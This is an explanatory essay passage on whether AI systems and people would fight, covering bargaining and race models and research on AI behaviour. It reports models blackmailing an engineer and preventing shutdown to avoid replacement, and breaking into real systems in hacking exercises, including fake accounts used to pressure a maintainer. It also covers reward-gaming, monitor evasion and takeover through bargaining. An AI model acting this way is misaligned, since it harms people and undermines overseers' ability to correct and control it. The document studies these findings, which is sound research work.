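Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing to lose. A right against deletion would work only for some payoffs, and people would be tempted to withdraw it because it leaves them worse off. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each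 side, and an attack ends all trading. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 that a successful surprise attack would bring.

Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they add that, if later trades count for less than earlier ones, peace generally just takes more trades. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total. The trades therefore have to be valuable enough as well as numerous enough. Even then, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

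### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would not need a bargain, because it could win with almost no losses and people would have nothing to sell it. A reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein's LessWrong summary of his paper, objected that even if ants could learn to bargain with people, it would do little to help them survive.

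Bargaining could turn out badly for people well before that point. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of winning a war but would lose the equivalent of 0.1% of whatever is in dispute by fighting. By Fearon's formula, it will accept no less than 98.9%, which leaves people at most 1.1%. A deal is still possible, but people would avoid war by giving up nearly everything, and an AI takeover could happen this way without any fighting.

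Salib and Goldstein reply that human work may stay worth buying for a long time because of comparative advantage. But work can keep some value and still not earn enough to feed the worker, as happened with England's horses. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that cooperation fails in their model if the number of trades is fixed in advance. An AI that could foresee when people would have nothing left to sell would have a reason to attack then, and people who expected that attack would have a reason to attack sooner.

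Trade does not remove the problem of shifting power either. In the ten-year example, trade worth more than 0.3 a year to the declining country would make waiting better than war only if the rising country let it keep the gains. The rising country could not make that sort of promise in the first place. Similarly, legal rights would protect AI systems while people were stronger, but once the AI systems became stronger, people would need them to respect human property.

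Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on using wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, reproduce freely or keep their activities private. These restrictions address the shift in power more directly than contracts do, but they work only while somebody can enforce them.

### Racing to build AI first

Rivalry between people can make AI more dangerous even if no AI takes part in it. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence. The rivals of that state would be in the position of the declining country in Fearon's theory.

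*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which no team attacks another. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

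Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly improves its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ / (en)

or full safety if the result is 1 or more. With μ set to 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

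| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity make the teams less careful. So does knowing more about their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more relative to risk-taking.

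Armstrong and colleagues assume that careless work can cause a disaster and that safety precautions always slow development, so their model cannot show that either is true, and its percentages are not forecasts. The model does not rely on biology, but old stories about competition could affect one of its inputs, e. A government that believes the stronger side always conquers will see a rival's success as ruin, which pushes e towards 1 and could make a race more dangerous even if the belief is false.

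Developers' behaviour in 2025 and 2026 fits the model only partly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. This is the kind of pressure found in the model, but the statement is not evidence that OpenAI has relaxed any requirements. A year later, as Salib and Goldstein note, Anthropic judged its Mythos system too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the model, a team with a comfortable lead can be this cautious, though a company that withholds one system may still hurry to build the next.

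Shared rules can relieve the pressure by slowing every team equally. In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. That year California also passed a law that, according to Salib and Goldstein, requires companies to test whether their most advanced systems could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Neither measure applies to a developer that stays out of both markets.

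### Cold War assumptions

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory, in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force on nuclear strategy. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how two sides that both preferred peace might still attack because each feared that the other was about to. Salib and Goldstein cite Schelling and write that classic models of great-power conflict look much like theirs.

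Game theory does not inherently favor conquest. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to explain why animals of the same species usually settle their contests without serious injury. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game, the prisoner's dilemma, a hundred times, both players cooperated in sixty of the rounds.

For the dependence test, Salib and Goldstein's argument comes down to this:

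1. People and a capable AI have conflicting goals.
2. Each would gain more from a successful surprise attack than from peace.
3. Neither can bind itself not to attack.
4. Both therefore attack, though both would prefer peace.

None of the premises is about human ancestry or superior species, so updating the biology doesn't change the argument. Only the second premise resembles Cold War models, and the conclusion depends on it. If a surprise attack brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. An AI that needed people to run its power stations might well be in that position. The payoffs have to come from facts about AI and the economy, which models of nuclear rivals cannot provide.

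The theory also treats each side's preferences as fixed. That made sense for American strategists, who could not change Soviet aims, but developers can retrain an AI unless it manages to resist. A more doubtful simplification, which Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, is to treat "humans" and "AIs" as two single players. This turns a dispute between a company and its software into a contest between two kinds of beings, much as in the older stories. In a real conflict, each side could include both people and AI systems, just as most of the fighters on Cortés's side were Indigenous.

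Some prizes, such as control of an off switch, may be hard to divide. Fearon thinks the parties could usually compensate each other or draw lots. In his basic case, a coin toss for the whole territory is worth 0.5 to each side, while war is worth 0.4. Powell argues that even when a prize is indivisible, there is therefore a bargain that both sides prefer to war. The difficulty is getting the loser to honour the toss, which is again a problem of keeping promises.

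Repeated dealings can make promises easier to keep, because a cheat loses future business. But repetition does not help when one party can eliminate the other. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, and a dead man cannot retaliate. Trade between them helps only if the survivor would lose business he values.

Fearon's states also have no court above them, but a company and an AI system in the same country could have one. AI might make some promises easier to check. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal workings, as a possible way to verify an AI's commitments. An AI could not inspect its owners' minds, so it would have to judge their promises by how they had treated earlier systems and whether courts had made them keep past promises.

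## What present AI systems do, and whether they copy it from human stories

Theories of bargaining take an AI system's preferences as given. Since 2025, researchers have been able to watch how capable systems behave when their work conflicts with what people want. In tests, some have blackmailed fictional employees, prevented their own shutdown and broken into real companies' computers. Three explanations compete, and they predict different things:

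| Explanation | When harmful behaviour should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A drive to dominate | Whenever the system can gain control, even if control does not help with its task | Little except a high risk of detection |
| Pursuit of a task by whatever means work | When harm helps to finish the task or earn a good score | Removing the obstacle, or making harm costly |
| Imitation of human text | When the situation resembles stories about rebellious machines | Changing the text the system learned from |

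### Threats of replacement

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its Claude 4 models. The programmer Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes the card's description of its best-known test. Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and according to the card it did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values.

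Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers, according to highlights reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model had a harmless business goal and could send emails and read sensitive information. The researchers either threatened to replace the model or gave the company a new direction that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer did harm in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal. In the main blackmail scenario, the blackmail rate was 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

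The researchers also varied the threat to the model and the goal conflict separately. A chart in Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) marks potential problems when either was present and none when both were absent. A drive to dominate should cause some harm even without either, because a model under no threat could still use secrets to gain influence. Harm under a goal conflict alone is consistent with a model pursuing a task.

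The model's goal does less to explain why it caused harm when it faced only the threat of replacement. In that version, the researchers told the model that its successor would have the same goal, so a system concerned only with the goal could have let the successor take over. The model's resistance looks more like attachment to its own survival, or like the behaviour of a fictional computer that wants to survive.

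Instructions not to cause such harm reduced it but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs in which it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it had written that the situation was a test. This difference is evidence against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious test. But the researchers did not control which of these it wrote, so something else in those runs may have influenced both what it wrote and whether it blackmailed the engineer.

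### Shutdown during a task

Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. Models worked through a series of maths problems and were warned that their computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took priority even if some problems were unfinished, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting altogether. This is strong evidence, at least in this setting, that the models resisted in order to finish the task, since clarifying the instructions should not remove a drive to dominate or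 a fear of death.

Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more often when researchers told them they would never run again afterwards. The task explanation fits this result less well, because the remaining maths problems would have gone unsolved either way. But the added statement makes the scene more like a story about a machine facing death.

### How much a contrived test can show

Anthropic designed the blackmail test so that the model had little choice but to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. According to the system card, when Claude Opus 4 had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the decision-makers. The blogger nostalgebraist complained in 2025 that the scenario was so clumsily written that a model trained on fiction would see where the plot was heading. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda,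 2026) also calls the scenario "highly contrived".

An extreme test can be a fair way to search for weaknesses, as when an engineer overloads a bridge to find out how it fails. But that doesn't justify treating the 96% blackmail rate as an estimate of how often an AI would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office.

Engels and Nanda also looked for the source of the blackmail in a version of Gemini that had completed only the first stage of training after learning from general text. In this stage, a model learns to copy example answers, often written by another model, called the teacher. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of questions with a different model's answers removed the blackmail, but dropping those questions from the training did not. The behaviour had largely come from the teacher, though the researchers could not identify which examples passed it on.

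*GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes related work by Arthur Conmy, who found that blackmail could pass from one model to another in this way even after researchers removed the examples that obviously displayed it. A model may therefore blackmail people because its teacher model would, but this does not explain why the teacher would. Similar results from sixteen models could also amount to fewer than sixteen independent pieces of evidence if some of the models learned from others or from the same source.

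### Break-ins during hacking exercises

By the summer of 2026, researchers had real incidents to study as well as fictional companies. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They also ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

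In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan for such packages. One system leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

Earlier in the same run, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It tried payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and returned to the exercise. This is what instrumental convergence would look like in an agent with a narrow goal, since Mythos 5 sought money only because its next step seemed to require it. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents.

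Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When Anthropic showed the evidence to separate copies of the model one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes:

| Change to the replay | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the internet was real | Wrote far more often that it might be real (88% against 11%), but continued about as often as before |
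| A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, immediately before its next step | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| The same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% of runs |

Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. A system trying to gain power over people would have little reason to stop when reminded of the exercise's limits. A system focused on finishing a task might stop but lose track of those limits a few steps later, as Mythos 5 did. The model also differs from the usual rebellious machine in fiction, which knows that its victims are real. It may still have been imitating other texts, such as accounts of hacking competitions, in which finding an unexpected way in usually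 counts as success.

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that suggested the attack was unauthorised. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but this was partly luck, because it carried on in most replays.

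All of these models had orders to attack something, so the incidents are poor evidence of how models behave when doing office work. Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated exercise with similar flaws. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a seriously harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in total by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with no known harm to anyone. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts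 to pressure its maintainer.

AISI had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that AISI believes this pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. It had not thought it necessary to tell them to leave real people alone. In October, UK AISI published results from replaying the incident under changed conditions. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

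A mistaken belief that everything was simulated therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour, even though Anthropic found that a plain enough statement did make Mythos 5 abandon its route. The model could recognise harm without acting on that recognition, which the orthogonality thesis allows. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate is weaker evidence of how they would behave outside a test.

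A model with a drive to dominate should also undermine the research meant to control it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier models in the role of coding assistant at an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research, but they did so openly. The study cannot rule out sabotage by later models or sabotage too subtle to confirm.

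### Pleasing the grader

Training could make a model reckless without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives this creates when a monitor catches only some violations of the safety rules.

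Suppose a model earns 10 points for finishing a task, can finish it only by breaking a rule, and loses 30 points if caught. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, breaking the rule earns an average of 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 points, while honest failure earns nothing, so training will favour the violation. If the monitor catches 40%, the average is −2 and training will favour honesty. But further training may make the model better at evading the monitor, which lowers the detection rate. Baum concludes that a model can learn to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than evidence of what people want. It may also learn to obey them only in situations that resemble safety training.

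In this version of the task explanation, the AI pursues a score instead of the task itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment in practice increasingly takes this form, for example when a coding model makes a program pass its tests without making it work.

In a small example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a random odd number. The message also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

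To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader preferred a compact style of code and that the developer's leaders preferred a longer one. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy used the compact style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only its developer would have a negative gap.

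Højmark and colleagues measured the gap in successive versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The gap grew from the early versions to the late ones, while similar gaps between users, developers and a fictional European law stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish the task only by using it. To check the method, they applied it to another model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The cheating version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

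The result may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The method also cannot show why a model sides with its grader. The model might value the score for its own sake, or it might seek approval to protect some other goal from retraining, which would be an example of instrumental convergence.

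### How traits spread during training

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to compare and test arguments so far made mostly in words. One of its predictions is that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, working out what the grader will reward can help in both a coding test and a negotiation, while a trick that fools one coding test is useless in a negotiation. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model.

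Some traits may spread without being useful because they accompany a rewarded one, as inaccuracy did in the simulated market that charged agents for every token. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation from biology using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and confirmed that it closely tracked the traits of real models during training. A harmful trait could spread this way too, so its presence does not prove that it helped the model.

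How common a trait becomes also depends on how common it was at the start. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting the spread of a behaviour from its frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward. With a constant advantage, the odds of the behaviour grow by the same factor at every step. The table compares two behaviours that earn equal rewards and whose odds double every hundred steps:

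| Training steps | Starts at 1% | Starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 500 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 1,500 | 99.7% | 77% |

If training stops after a thousand steps, one behaviour has become common and the other is still rare, even though the grader scored them the same way. Geodesic, a British research group, calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer" and has illustrated it with a simplified mathematical model. Imitation and the pursuit of reward can therefore work together, because human text may determine which behaviours a model tries first.

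### Pretraining on good and bad examples

Language models first learn to imitate human writing, in a stage called pretraining. That writing includes novels, film plots, news and research papers about dangerous AI. Developers then give the model the role of an AI assistant. If most of the pretraining text about AI systems describes them as deceitful or rebellious, the model may act that way in its role. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, wrote about this possibility in 2025, calling it self-fulfilling misalignment.

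That January, Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related idea by training models on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of cheating for reward but contained no examples of it. The models then cheated more in some tests, though ordinary training afterwards removed the most serious behaviour.

In a larger experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The systems behaved badly in the documents given to one version and well in those given to the other.

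The researchers then asked each model what an AI would do in thousands of situations, with one acceptable and one harmful option. One question, based on the forecast *AI 2027*, asked whether an AI designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers or to its own values. Some of the questions matched the situations in the invented documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The models chose the harmful option at these rates:

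| Pretraining text | Matching questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model choosing at random would pick the harmful one half the time. The rates of 45% and 51% are close to that, so they do not establish that stories had made those models inclined to rebel. The good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to situations the documents did not cover. The bad examples raised the rate by only six points on matching questions and had no effect on the textbook questions.

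The effects partly survived later training. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra documents about bad AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But some models that received the bad examples only near the end of pretraining remained worse.

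Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each version, and their models were too small to work as agents. Answering a question about an AI's choice is also very different from making that choice during ten hours of work. The later training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that Højmark and colleagues studied.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI. The filter removed both text about hostile machines such as HAL and general discussion of AI, which together made up about 9% of the pretraining documents. The invented documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction. If models learn bad behaviour from text about dangerous AI, warnings from safety researchers may contribute as much as old films.

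According to Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes responded as though it were in a fictional scenario from the company's own research on deceptive AI. Transcripts from that research had ended up in the pretraining text. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it believed the blackmail had originally come from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. It also reported that its newer models no longer blackmailed anyone in that test. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment like Tice's on models large enough to act as agents.

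### Stories as causes and as evidence

A model can learn behaviour from a story in its training data even if the science behind the story was wrong. Critics who say that people project animal instincts onto machines may therefore be right about where the idea came from but wrong to expect machines to lack the corresponding behaviour, because developers have trained them on stories containing those projections.

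Imitation would also weaken the tests as evidence for instrumental convergence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that present models resist replacement because they work out that staying on would serve their goals. If models would blackmail the engineer 80% of the time if this explanation is true, and 20% of the time if it is false, one case of blackmail raises its probability to 80%. If imitation would raise the 20% figure to 60%, the same case raises the probability to only 57%.

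This discount should be largest for tests that resemble familiar fiction. Many stories feature a threatened computer that discovers a guilty secret, so blackmail in that situation is weak evidence that the model reasoned about its goals. Far fewer stories feature a computer that looks for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, or gives an even number to please a grader. Some cases will remain ambiguous because a model may have been trained on the work of Omohundro and Bostrom. If it then resists shutdown for the reasons they gave, it is both copying human text and reasoning about its goals.

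Whether a model copies bad behavior from human stories or learns it through reinforcement learning also affects what developers should do. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so developers could correct some imitation without restarting training. But a model that started with good habits could still lose them during reinforcement learning if breaking the rules earned a higher score and the monitor rarely detected it.
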